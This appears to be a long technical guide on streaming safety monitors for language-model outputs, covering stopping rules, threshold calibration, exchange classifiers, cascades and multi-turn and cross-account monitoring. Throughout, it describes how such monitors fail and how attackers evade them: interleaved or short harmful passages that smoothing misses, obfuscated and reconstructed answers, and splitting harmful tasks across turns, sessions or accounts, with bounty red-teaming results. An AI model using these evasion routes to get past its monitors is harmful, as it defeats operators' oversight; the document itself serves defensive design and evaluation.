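A trained gate scores every token, often hundreds per response, and the operator needs a rule that turns those scores into a single decision to stop or continue. The simplest rule stops the response when any score reaches a threshold. But a threshold that works for a classifier that judges each response once can fail badly in a gate, because the gate applies it at every token and stops the first time a score reaches it.

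### Every token is another chance to err

Suppose each token of a harmless response has a probability p of crossing the threshold, independently of the others. The gate then stops a harmless response of n tokens with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, which many operators would tolerate in a classifier that judges each response once, the gate stops almost every harmless response of 1,000 tokens. At 1 in 10,000 it stops 9.5% of them, and at 1 in a million 0.1%. With p at 1 in 10,000, the gate stops only 1% of harmless 100-token responses, so testing a threshold on short answers greatly underestimates how often it will stop harmless long ones.

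High scores tend to cluster because a gate reads almost the same text at one token as at the next. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measured this for a monitor that tries to detect when a model starts making things up. On text without such errors, neighbouring scores had a correlation of 0.94, and the correlation lasted about 22 tokens. If each stretch of 22 tokens counted as one independent chance of a false alarm, a 1,000-token response would have about 45 chances. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 per chance would then stop about 0.45% of harmless responses, instead of the 9.5% expected if every token were independent.

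This is only a rough guide, because the correlation between ordinary scores doesn't show how closely the rare high ones cluster. Whatever the correlation, the false alarm rate for whole responses lies between p and np, here 0.01% and 10%. That range is too wide to be useful, so the operator has to measure the rate directly.

### Runs of high scores

A monitor can tolerate stray errors by waiting for more than one high score. Li and colleagues let the operator choose a number k and stop the response once k tokens have scored as harmful. With a larger k, the monitor raises fewer false alarms but misses more harm. If the count covers the whole response, long responses also have more chances to reach k. For example, if 1% of harmless tokens score as harmful, a harmless response of 1,000 tokens contains ten such tokens on average.

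Requiring the high scores to come in a row avoids this build-up. If 1% of tokens scored high and scores were independent, two high scores in a row would occur at only 1 in 10,000 tokens. But high scores tend to cluster, which makes the gain much smaller. If half of all high scores are followed by another, the rate falls only to 0.5%.

HaloGuard 2.0 combines both ideas. It stops a response when one score is at least 0.975 or two scores in a row are at least 0.70, and later scores can't reverse that decision. Lenin and colleagues explain that a single threshold fires on isolated spikes, so their gate acts on a lone score only if it is very high. The first condition catches short answers, such as a reply containing only the door code. The second catches harm that develops gradually without producing a very high score. This second condition comes from Qwen3Guard-Stream, which requires two unsafe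 tokens in a row for every flag.

For the English model, Lenin and colleagues considered only rules that can fire on a harmful response of one to three tokens. Rules that require a long run of high scores miss these responses but still do well on benchmarks whose harmful responses are long, and most test sets contain too few short ones for the misses to affect F1. Their multilingual gate can't stop a reply of one or two tokens, because it fires only after three consecutive scores of at least 0.675. The English rule also has a gap, because a response whose scores alternate between 0.9 and 0.6 triggers neither part of the rule.

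### What smoothing hides

A gate can also average its recent scores, so that one stray high score can't flag a whole response. Cunningham and colleagues train their probe on a 16-token sliding mean, but at run time they replace it with an exponential average,

mₜ = a zₜ + (1 − a) mₜ₋₁

where zₜ is the logit, the probe's output before conversion into a probability, and a is the weight on the newest token. This needs only one stored number, whereas a sliding mean needs the last 16 logits.

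Smoothing also hides short harmful passages. Suppose harmless tokens have a logit of −4, harmful tokens have a logit of 4, and the gate stops the response when the 16-token mean reaches 0. With k harmful tokens in the window, the mean is

[4k − 4(16 − k)] / 16 = k/2 − 4

This reaches 0 only if k is at least 8. The gate therefore misses a four-token door code and catches a longer harmful passage only at its eighth token. If every third token is harmful, no window contains more than six harmful tokens, so the gate never fires, no matter how long the response is.

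An exponential average has a similar weakness, but at a different point. With a = 2/17, which is commonly used to approximate a 16-token window, an average that starts at −4 crosses 0 at the sixth harmful token in a row. An operator who switches from one average to the other therefore has to set the threshold again.

A gate trained on latched labels should miss fewer short harmful passages, because its score stays high after the harm has passed. A gate can stop even a four-token reply if it averages the token scores available so far instead of waiting for a full window.

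The 2025 paper *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* lists other ways to combine token scores, such as taking the mean over a whole text or the highest rolling average. The mean over a whole response works poorly for a gate because a long harmless opening dilutes the high scores of any harmful content that follows.

### Add up the evidence

A cumulative sum keeps evidence for longer than a short window does. The statistician E. S. Page introduced the method in 1954 to detect a lasting change in a series of measurements. For a gate, the sum is

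Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − r)

where r is a reference value, and the gate stops the response when S reaches a limit h. The sum rises when logits are above r and falls when they are below it. Because it can't fall below zero, a long harmless opening doesn't build up credit that later harm would have to cancel.

Itkin uses the textbook reference value, halfway between the average logits of the two kinds of token. In the example above this is 0, so each harmless token cancels a harmful one. If every third token is harmful, the sum never rises above 4. Catching such content requires a lower reference value. With r = −3, each harmful token adds 7 and each harmless token subtracts 1. The same sequence then reaches 27 at the fifth harmful token, which exceeds a threshold of h = 25.

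The lower reference value also causes false alarms in long, harmless responses on sensitive topics. Suppose a visitor asks how locks fail, and the logits stay at −2.8 throughout the answer. Each token scores below 0.06 but adds 0.2 to the sum, so the gate stops the answer after 125 tokens, though it would let a shorter answer in the same style finish.

The table applies each rule to these invented logits. The harmful tokens in the second and third columns have a logit of 4, and the harmless text around them has a logit of −4.

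| Rule | One stray harmless token at 2 | Four-token code | Every third token harmful | Long harmless answer at −2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One logit of at least 0 | False alarm | Stops at 1st token | Stops at 1st harmful token | No stop |
| HaloGuard 2.0's two-part rule | No stop | Stops at 1st token | Stops at 1st harmful token | No stop |
| Three logits in a row of at least 0 | No stop | Stops at 3rd token | Missed | No stop |
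| 16-token mean of at least 0 | No stop | Missed | Missed | No stop |
| Exponential average of at least 0 (a = 2/17) | No stop | Missed | Missed | No stop |
| Cumulative sum (r = −3, h = 25) | No stop | Stops at 4th token | Stops at 5th harmful token | False alarm after 125 tokens |

The table makes the first two rules look better than they are, because every harmful token in it has a high score. If a harmful passage has logits of only −1, the cumulative sum stops it at the 13th token and none of the other rules fires. But the cumulative sum doesn't help if the digits of the code are 100 tokens apart, because the harmless text between them brings the sum back to zero each time.

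*SafeDream* (2026) adds up evidence over the turns of a conversation and never lets the sum fall below zero. Its reference value is the average log-odds in harmless conversations, which is meant to keep the sum near zero when nothing is wrong. Upward and downward steps balance on average, but the limit at zero blocks some of the downward ones, so the sum tends to grow as a harmless conversation gets longer. A somewhat higher reference value would prevent this.

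The sum also gives a rough estimate of where the harm began. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) treats the last point where the sum was zero as the start of an attack hidden in a request. An operator could use the same estimate to decide how much text to remove from the screen when the monitor stops a response late.

Itkin's experiments suggest that better token scores matter more than a better stopping rule. On 2,700 responses, 943 of which contained made-up claims, Itkin allowed each detector an average of one false alarm per 100 correct tokens. Replacing a linear classifier with a nonlinear one shortened the delay by 12.9 tokens, and adding a cumulative sum shortened it by another 4.5. These delays cover only the errors the detectors caught, which ranged from 21% to 40% depending on the detector, so a detector can have a short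 delay and still miss many errors. One false alarm per 100 tokens is also far more than a chat service could accept. Harmful content may be easier to recognise than made-up claims, so the figures don't carry over directly.

### Tests that remain valid at every token

A gate tests the null hypothesis that a response is harmless, and a false alarm occurs when it rejects that hypothesis even though it is true. *Anytime-valid sequential testing for elicitable functionals via supermartingales* (2022) explains that repeating a test designed for a fixed amount of data inflates its false-alarm rate. An anytime-valid test avoids this because its chance of ever rejecting a true null hypothesis is at most α, however often anyone looks at the data.

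One such test compares how well two explanations fit the scores:

Mₜ = P(scores so far | harmful) / P(scores so far | harmless)

If the response is harmless, the chance that M ever reaches 1/α is at most α, by Ville's inequality. To keep false alarms to at most 0.1%, the gate would stop when M reaches 1,000. A cumulative sum that resets at zero loses this guarantee, because each reset discards evidence that the response is harmless. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) acknowledges that its own detector lacks the guarantee and that its false-alarm rate has to be measured.

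The guarantee for M depends on knowing both probabilities, but in practice a gate has to estimate them. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared two tests of this kind with a single threshold calibrated on examples. On maths solutions from a Mistral model, the anytime-valid test exceeded its false-alarm limit when that was set to 5% or 10%. The single threshold caught the most harmful responses on FineHarm, while a variant of the sequential test with a calibrated threshold caught the most on a set of red-team conversations. The single threshold raised its alarms earlier on both sets.

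Tests based on such ratios also tend to need more data than a test with a fixed sample size. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) avoids the need for most of this extra data by starting from an ordinary test with a maximum sample size N. After n observations, the method calculates Qₙ, the probability that the final test will reject the null hypothesis, given the data so far and assuming the null hypothesis holds for the remaining observations. The test stops as soon as Qₙ reaches a threshold γ.

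For example, suppose a gate monitors responses of 400 tokens. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the scores of harmless tokens are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The final test rejects if the sum of all 400 scores exceeds 33.4, which happens for 4.75% of harmless responses. If Sₙ is the sum so far and Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function, then

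Qₙ = 1 − Φ((33.4 − Sₙ) / √(400 − n))

If the scores in a response average 0.3, the sum is 30 and Q is 0.42 after 100 tokens, and the sum is 60 and Q is 0.97 after 200. With γ = 0.95, the gate has stopped by token 200, because 200 harmless tokens would rarely bring the sum back below 33.4. By Ville's inequality, at most 0.0475/0.95 = 5% of harmless responses ever reach γ.

*Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) had already built sequential tests from the same probability. Holmes and Walker added a way to set γ by simulation, which gives a false-alarm rate of exactly α instead of at most α. Their threshold can therefore be lower, so the test detects more real effects. The method also works when Q isn't a martingale. In one of their examples, it detected a real effect 91% of the time with up to 510 observations, compared with 44% for a test based on likelihood ratios. The ordinary test detected it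 90% of the time with 500 observations.

The method requires a maximum response length and a way to simulate harmless scores, including their correlation. It also has the same weaknesses as the final test. A test based on the sum over the whole response is a poor choice for responses that turn harmful late. In the example, if the first 390 scores average 0 and the last ten are 3 each, the sum is only 30 and the gate never fires.

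The guarantee covers only false alarms under the stated null hypothesis, so a gate that never stops any response would satisfy it. Holmes and Walker's detection rates assume a constant shift in the mean, which an attacker has no reason to produce. Schirmer and colleagues show that an operator can instead calibrate the threshold to limit the share of harmful responses missed. This limit assumes that harmful responses come from the same distribution as the calibration examples, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt.

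### Calibrate for a fixed false-alarm budget

Calibration is simpler than these tests make it seem, because each rule reduces a finished response to one number, the highest value its statistic reached. For a rule that stops at a single score, this is the highest score in the response. For a rule that needs two in a row, the statistic is the lower score in each neighbouring pair, and the number is the highest of these. The gate would have stopped the response if and only if that number reached the threshold. Calibrating on these highest values therefore accounts for both checking the response repeatedly and the correlation between scores.

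1. Set the budget per response, for example 0.1% of harmless responses. If a conversation has 20 replies and false alarms are independent, this interrupts about 2% of harmless conversations.
2. Collect harmless responses from the service's own traffic, with their natural mix of lengths. Exclude any that helped to train the gate or choose the rule. Have people check the highest-scoring ones, because harmful responses left in the sample would push the threshold up.
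3. Run the gate on every response to the end without stopping it, using the same smoothing and starting values as in the live service, and record the peak.
4. Choose the lowest threshold that keeps the number of crossings within the limit. For n responses and a budget ε, the formula that Schirmer and colleagues use allows m crossings if (m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε. With 10,000 responses and a budget of 0.1%, m is 9.
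5. Apply the threshold to harmful responses with known onsets, and measure how many the gate catches and how late. To compare rules, calibrate each one to the same budget first.
6. Run the gate on live traffic without letting it stop anything, and check that the flag rate is close to the budget. Recalibrate when the gate, the protected model or the traffic changes.

The formula in step 4 keeps the false-alarm rate within the budget on average over possible calibration samples, but an unlucky sample can give a threshold that is too low. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 0.1%, the operator can allow at most four of 10,000 responses to cross the threshold, by an exact binomial calculation. With fewer than 999 responses, no threshold satisfies the formula for a 0.1% budget.

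A strict budget can make a monitor miss more harm. *Run One, Get Two* calibrated three gates on 1,703 safe responses. When the budget fell from 5% to 1%, Qwen3Guard-Stream's detection rate dropped from 84.7% to 61.0%, and its median delay more than doubled, to 17 tokens. ToRA's detection rate fell by a similar amount, to 59.5%. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated to a much stricter 0.1% on a public set of chat conversations, and tested their final system on live traffic for a month without letting it act.

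A single threshold can also be too strict in one part of a response and too lax in another if the scores for harmless text change with position. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) corrects for this by comparing each score with reference scores from the same part of the text. The corrected scores still depend on one another because the paper's windows overlap, so a gate that uses this method still needs calibration on whole responses.

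A gate that meets its overall budget can still have a high false-alarm rate for some groups of users. If 1% of harmless responses concern building security and all the false alarms fall on them, a gate with a 0.1% budget stops one in ten of those responses. The operator should report false alarms by topic as well as overall. Setting a separate threshold for each topic is harder, since the gate would have to identify the topic first. Lenin and colleagues kept one rule for all six benchmarks for a similar reason, and found that separate thresholds would have inflated their average F1 by about three points.

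## Read the response together with the request and earlier turns

A stopping rule can't help if the text the gate scores contains no sign of harm. If the assistant gives the door code as four ordinary words that only the request explains, the gate has to read the request to catch it. If the assistant gives the code one digit at a time over four replies, the gate has to read the earlier turns.

### Two weaknesses of separate classifiers

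In January 2026, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* named the two weaknesses of the company's earlier safeguards, which judged requests and responses separately. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters harmful information over a longer text and has the model reassemble it. In an output obfuscation attack, the user has the model disguise its answer.

Cunningham and colleagues note that many disguised responses can be understood without the request. Training the response classifier on more disguised examples may be enough to catch those, but not the ones whose meaning depends on the request. The same four words could be the door code in one conversation and a shopping list in another, and a classifier that reads only the response has to give them the same score. A builder can test for this by reversing the matched pair, so that the gate receives one response with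 two different requests, only one of which makes the response harmful.

### How an exchange classifier works

An exchange classifier first reads the request on its own, as a request filter does. While the model writes, the classifier receives the response in batches of tokens and scores each batch together with the conversation so far. If the score crosses the threshold, the service stops the response. The classifier stores its intermediate results so it doesn't have to reread the request for every batch.

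Cunningham and colleagues expected that reading the response in context would help against both scattered requests and coded answers. To answer a scattered request, the model often has to put the pieces together, and the result tends to resemble the ciphers that request classifiers learn to block. A coded answer is easier to recognise when the classifier can see the instructions for the code. Their existing request classifier worked well on responses read this way, without special training.

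Giving the classifier the request and earlier turns solves only part of the problem. Even with the key to a disguise, a small classifier may fail to follow a substitution that the larger protected model follows easily. The key may also be outside the text that the classifier receives, for example in a file that the assistant opened. And a classifier that reads the request can learn to judge by the request alone, so it still needs matched pairs in training.

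A probe may have an advantage with disguised answers. The protected model has to work out an answer to disguise it, so its activations may represent the plain meaning as well as the disguise. Anthropic claims that attackers find internal representations much harder to manipulate than the output. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, the probe's errors did differ from an external classifier's, but those tests don't show that the probe detects disguised content.

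### What a disguise costs the attacker

The two attacks that cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49% differed even more when measured against guessing. Cunningham and colleagues took the questions from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, so guessing would give about 25%. The first attack cut the model's margin over guessing from 49 points to 7, a loss of about 85%, and the second cut it to 24, a loss of about half.

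The difference between the two disguises matters because an attacker can choose whichever one reduces accuracy least, and testing only two gives little reason to think that 49% is the best an attacker can do. Neither disguise depended on the request for its meaning, so the figures don't measure how much accuracy an attacker loses with the kind that an exchange classifier is most needed to detect. A more capable model may also write accurately in a disguise that confused Claude Opus 4.

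### Screen all traffic cheaply

The exchange classifier took about 50% more computation to run than the older pair of classifiers, because a larger model now read every response. A cascade reduces the computation by screening all traffic with a lightweight classifier and sending only the suspicious part to a more computationally demanding one. The lightweight classifier can use a low threshold, since a false alarm at that stage uses some extra computation but doesn't interrupt the user.

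In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first-stage classifier cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second-stage classifier costs 1 unit per query, the cascade costs

1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units

The first stage accounts for 77% of this. The complete system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Most of that saving came from the updated second-stage classifier, which used 3 times less compute on its own. The cascade contributed the remaining factor of about 1.8.

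The production system replaces the first stage with a probe, which costs almost nothing and escalates about 5.5% of traffic. The cost falls to about 0.055 units, an eighth of the first cascade's. Anthropic puts the total at roughly 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. When the probe escalates an exchange, the system combines the two outputs:

z(final) = 0.55 z(probe) + 0.45 z(classifier)

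If the probe's logit is 2 and the classifier's is −4, the combined logit is −0.7, which corresponds to a score of 0.33. A low classifier score can therefore outweigh a high probe score, but the probe still affects the result.

A cascade can't catch what its first stage misses. If the probe escalates 97% of harmful responses and the second stage catches 95% of those, the system catches 92%. Builders should therefore measure the first stage's recall separately, including on late-onset and disguised responses. Because escalation happens partway through a response, the second check also adds to the lag the release buffer has to cover.

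| System | Compute relative to the older pair | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5% | 0.050% |

For every 100,000 queries in December 2025, the production system's probe escalated about 5,500 and the whole system flagged about 50. Anthropic describes this 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, an 87% drop from the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for its original system. But the 0.05% counts flags on all queries, some of which may have been real attacks. The drop is only about a third when measured against the older pair in the table, and the two systems in the middle refused fewer queries than the production system. The rates come from different periods and different protected models, so small differences may mean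 little. On these figures, the production system's clear advantage is that it uses less compute.

### Four systems against paid attackers

Cunningham and colleagues also paid people to attack each system. Participants received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and looked for a method of getting detailed answers to all of them. The top reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000. For each question, a language model wrote a marking scheme based on answers from an unguarded model, and an answer counted if it earned at least half the unguarded model's marks. An attack was again high-risk if it succeeded on more than five questions.

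| System | Protected model | High-risk attacks | Queries | Attacks per million queries | Chance of so few if no better than the older pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.25 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.11 |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.15 |

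The last column comes from a one-sided conditional test. The first two systems had 15 high-risk attacks between them, and the exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, or 24.5%. If it were no better than the older pair, each of the 15 attacks would have had a 24.5% chance of being one of its own. The chance that it would have two or fewer is

Σ C(15, k) × 0.245ᵏ × 0.755¹⁵⁻ᵏ for k = 0, 1, 2 ≈ 0.25

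Anthropic states that the exchange classifier cut successful attempts by more than half. The observed rates agree, but the counts are too small to establish it, since a result at least this favourable would occur about one time in four even if the classifier brought no improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true halving at the 5% significance level, each system would need roughly two million queries.

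The three newer systems together had 8 attacks in 993,000 queries, and the same test against the older pair gives a p-value of 0.045. This is better evidence that the newer designs are stronger, but it is still modest. The systems were grouped after the results were known, and the test treats attacks as independent, although a participant who finds one weakness may submit several variants of it. There is no good evidence for ranking the newer systems against each other. With a single attack on the production system, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from 0.1 to 28 per million, which includes the older pair's 18.7.

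The campaigns also differed in ways that no test on the counts can correct. The protected models changed, although Cunningham and colleagues think this mattered little because the classifiers largely determine how robust a system is. From the two-stage cascade onwards, they replaced four of the eight questions, raised the rewards for attacks that worked on every question, and showed participants the old questions with their marking schemes. This probably helped the attackers. They also stopped counting queries against a limited allowance, which may have encouraged more careless queries and so lowered the rate. Even in the first comparison, the exchange classifier saw the request and also used a larger model than the old response classifier, so some of its advantage may come from the model's size.

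The number of attacks that worked on all eight questions follows the same pattern. Four were found against the older pair, and one against the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours to find. The bounty campaigns found none against the two cascades, but expert testers outside the bounty programme found some against the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The production system's campaign lasted an estimated 1,736 hours, and its one high-risk attack took 30 hours to find.

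### Remember what earlier turns disclosed

An exchange classifier can also catch harmful content split across turns if its input includes the earlier turns and it can recognise the combination. Many monitors judge each turn separately. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites tests in which human attackers using several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Single-turn attacks had succeeded less than 10% of the time against the same defences.

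Dividing a task also avoids many of the drawbacks of disguise, because the model can write each piece in plain language. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) tested division on 50 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. GPT-5 answered correctly only 1.3% of the time when asked directly, mostly because it refused. When a weaker model split each question into harmless-looking parts and combined GPT-5's replies, accuracy rose to 50.6%. Some of those correct answers may be lucky guesses, but the best of the other attacks reached only 18.7%. On several models with weaker safeguards, ordinary jailbreaks did as well as division or better.

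The most direct defence is to read the whole conversation at every turn. Storing intermediate results reduces the compute needed for rereading, as it does within a single response, but a very long conversation may still exceed the monitor's input window. A monitor that keeps only the last few turns needs less compute, but it misses a code whose first digit appeared before those turns.

Keeping one risk score per turn isn't enough either. *Cognitive Firewall* cites an analysis showing that averaging these scores is inadequate by construction, and the door code example shows why. If every reply containing one digit scores 0.1, four replies with the digits 4, 7, 1 and 9 average 0.1, and so do four replies that all repeat the 4. Adding the scores doesn't help, since both conversations total 0.4. The monitor has to record what the replies disclosed as well as how suspicious each one looked.

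Several designs keep a more useful record. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tracks how far the conversation has drifted in meaning, what the assistant has disclosed so far, and whether its refusals have softened. It measures success partly by time to detection, which an operator can count in turns. For a known secret such as the door code, a monitor could keep an exact list of the digits released, as long as it recognises every digit. But for most harmful topics, nobody can list all the pieces and dangerous combinations in advance.

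Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, let a network learn what to remember. An encoder converts each message from the user into a list of numbers, and a recurrent network uses it to update a stored state h:

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) hₜ₋₁ + zₜ h̃ₜ

Here h̃ₜ is the proposed new state and zₜ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the old state that h̃ₜ replaces. If z is 0.2 for ten harmless turns in a row, only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the earlier state remains. The network can be trained to keep z low when earlier content matters, but this isn't guaranteed.

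DeepContext had an F1 of 0.84 on 210 multi-turn attacks and 800 harmless conversations, compared with 0.67 for each of two leading open models, and took less than 20 ms to run. However, the attacks had a median of seven turns and the harmless conversations only four, so a monitor that keeps information from earlier turns could score higher because of length alone. Albrethsen and colleagues work at Highflame, the company behind DeepContext. Some of their test conversations also come from the same datasets as the training data, though the examples differ. Their encoder processes the user's messages but not the assistant's replies, so if a visitor asks four innocent questions and the assistant reveals one digit in each reply, the digits never enter the stored state.

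| What the monitor keeps | What it can catch | What it can miss within a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The last few turns | Pieces that come close together | Pieces that have left the window |
| A learned summary of the user's messages | Requests that gradually become harmful | Details in the assistant's replies |
| A ledger of disclosed pieces | Combinations listed in advance | Unlisted combinations, or pieces it doesn't recognise |
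| The whole conversation | Any combination the classifier recognises | Combinations it doesn't recognise, or text beyond its input window |

### When the pieces go to separate accounts

All four kinds of record cover only one conversation. If a visitor gets the first digit in one session and the second in another, a monitor that starts afresh each session never has more than one digit. Keeping a record for each account solves this as long as the visitor uses the same account. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of a lightweight sequential monitor that Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed in 2025. That monitor follows a user's requests through a session, so changing session or identity in effect erases its memory.

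Detection can drop sharply when a monitor sees only part of an attack. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor on AI agents that carried out computer-security tasks in small steps. At modest false-alarm rates, the monitor caught essentially every attack whose steps were all in one context, but only 20% of those whose steps were spread across separate contexts.

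Their remedy groups traffic by meaning instead of by account. An ordinary monitor first scores each new context. The system then assigns the context to a cluster of similar ones from all users and stores it if it is suspicious. If the new context looks suspicious, or its cluster has accumulated enough suspicion, a language model reads the most suspicious contexts together and decides whether to block the current request. The system adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

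With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, this system caught 65.8% of attacks while interrupting 1.47% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false-alarm rate. Both did better when the ratio was 10 to 1. A real service probably has a far smaller share of attacks than either test, and few chat services could accept interrupting 1.47% of harmless conversations. The clustering also depends on the pieces of an attack resembling one another, and Brown and colleagues found in their own red-teaming that one attack could be spread over several clusters.

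TwinGate filters requests without using account information. One encoder learns to place requests that serve the same harmful aim close together, even if their topics differ. A second encoder, kept fixed during training, prevents harmless requests on a similar topic from raising an alarm. Sun and colleagues report that TwinGate detected more than 76% of harmful aims with a false-alarm rate below 0.2%.

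Two of TwinGate's developers later worked on *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which studies the limits of any such method. It considers pieces that are harmless alone and that ordinary users also request. If four new accounts each ask for one piece, they may belong to four strangers or to one person who will combine the answers. When the messages, times and account details are the same in both cases, no monitor can tell them apart. Analysing the responses more closely doesn't help, because the model would write the same responses in both cases.

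The service can then stop attacks only by refusing harmless requests too. Let D be the smallest number of harmless requests that it would have to refuse in order to block one necessary piece of every harmful task, and B the number it is willing to refuse. The lowest achievable attack success rate is

max(0, 1 − B/D)

This assumes that the attacker gets one attempt per piece and that the attacker's request can't be distinguished from the harmless ones. The dataset contains 91 programming tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. D is 1,998, so stopping every attack would mean refusing 17.5% of the harmless requests. If the service refuses only 1% of them, B is about 114 and attacks still succeed at least 94% of the time.

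Retries make this worse. If each attempt to get a piece has a 0.2 probability of passing the monitor, an attacker has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting it within ten independent attempts. Sun and colleagues tested ten policies, including an adapted TwinGate and one given the exact contribution of each request. None stopped the attacks while keeping refusals to at most 1% of harmless requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of unrelated ones.

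The tasks are synthetic, and the researchers chose how to distribute the harmless requests among accounts, so the percentages don't describe any real service. The theory applies only if ordinary users need the pieces. The operator can forbid each digit of the door code because nobody needs a single digit, but it can't do the same when the pieces are ordinary chemistry or programming.

When the pieces do have ordinary uses, the service needs evidence about who is asking. If most people who request a sensitive piece return under recognisable accounts, the service can refuse that piece to new accounts with little effect on established users. This works against an attacker who makes one attempt through new accounts, but not against one who can keep trying and learn from the refusals. Sun and colleagues therefore suggest linking identities more reliably, making new ones harder or more expensive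 to create, or controlling how people use the answers. A later review of accounts may also find links that were not visible when the service had to decide.

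## Predict where the response is heading

A gate that reads all the text so far (the request, the earlier turns and the prefix) can judge whether the response has already broken the policy, or forecast whether it will. A forecast estimates q, the chance that the finished response will be harmful. In principle, this lets the gate stop the assistant before it writes the first digit of the door code. Training a gate to forecast is difficult because a dataset records only one ending for each prefix.

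### Average over sampled endings

StreamGuard, the gate that *Predict, Don't React* presents, learns from endings that other language models write. To label a prefix, the researchers have those models finish it several times. A classifier for finished text then scores each completed response from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful), and the average becomes the training target:

v = (o₁ + o₂ + … + oₘ) / m

where oᵢ is the score of the i-th completed response and m is the number of continuations. The gate learns to predict v from the request and the prefix. Once trained, it scores each new token directly and needs no samples.

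Suppose a visitor asks how to get in after six, and the assistant begins "The quickest way in at that hour is". Of ten sampled continuations, three give the door code and score 1, while seven send the visitor to reception and score 0. The target is 0.3. For a score p, the cross-entropy is

−0.3 log p − 0.7 log(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = 0.3. The gate therefore learns to treat this opening as somewhat risky, even if the original response in the dataset went on to give the code. Copying that response's label would have set the target to 1. Qwen3Guard-Stream's developers also sampled continuations, but they used them to find the first unsafe token.

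Ten samples give only a rough target. The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 10) ≈ 0.14, and the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 65%. A copied label is equivalent to a single sample, with a standard error of 0.46. StreamGuard uses 16 continuations per prefix, four from each of four models, which would reduce the standard error to 0.11. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 84 samples, but a builder rarely needs that many because training covers many similar prefixes and random errors in their targets partly cancel out.

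### When the attacked model continues differently

Errors don't cancel out if the sampled endings come from the wrong distribution. Suppose an attacker's request makes the assistant give the code in eight of ten continuations of the same opening. The correct forecast is 0.8, but more samples from the original models would only give a more precise estimate of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the gate lets the opening through and can catch the code only if the gate's score rises once the digits appear.

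The gate also reads the request, so it could learn to score this attack higher. But that requires training it on similar attacks, with responses sampled from models that comply with them.

The choice of sampling model matters even without an attacker. *Predict, Don't React* trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter gate on continuations from different models, then tested them on 813 unsafe responses and measured false alarms on the safe responses in XSTest.

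| Source of the continuations | Caught on time | Caught late | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93.8% | 1.6% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.9% | 6.3% | 7.8% | 4.4% |
| Two Llama and two Qwen models | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |

Switching from Llama to Qwen more than doubled the share of responses that the gate caught late or missed, from 6.2% to 14.1%. Mixing models makes the targets depend less on one model's behavior, but it doesn't help against an attack that works on the protected model and on none of the four sampling models.

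Using the highest of the continuation scores instead of the average makes the forecast more cautious. The target for the visitor's opening would then be 1. This change raised the share caught on time to 95.1%, but it also raised false alarms to 6.8%.

### What the timing test measures

The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, in its strict setting, caught 89.9% of the same 813 responses on time and missed 7.9%. Its false-alarm rate on XSTest was 4.6%, so StreamGuard's advantage doesn't come from flagging more responses of every kind. StreamGuard's gains over this strong competitor are modest. Its average F1 across six sets of responses was 81.9, compared with 80.4 for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

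However, they are weak evidence that a gate can predict harm. The test set marks unsafe sentences, not tokens, and a stop counts as on time if it comes by the end of the marked sentence, so a gate can fire after the last digit of the door code and still count as on time. The marked sentence is the first one in 91% of the responses, so harm follows a harmless sentence in only about 73.

The training data have a similar gap. The researchers sampled continuations only for unsafe requests, because all the unsafe responses in their data came from such requests. The training data therefore include no safe requests that get unsafe responses, such as the case where the assistant gives directions for a parcel and adds the door code. As a result, the gate can reduce its training error by relying on the request.

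To save compute, a builder can label only about every eighth token, which made almost no difference to the results in the paper's tests. But harm in those tests usually came in the first sentence, so they don't show whether sparse labels are enough when harm comes later. Builders can also reuse the targets for a different gate, because they are attached to pieces of text rather than to one model's tokens. A small Gemma gate trained on targets built for Llama missed only 3.5% of the unsafe responses.

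### Let a forecast cancel a stop

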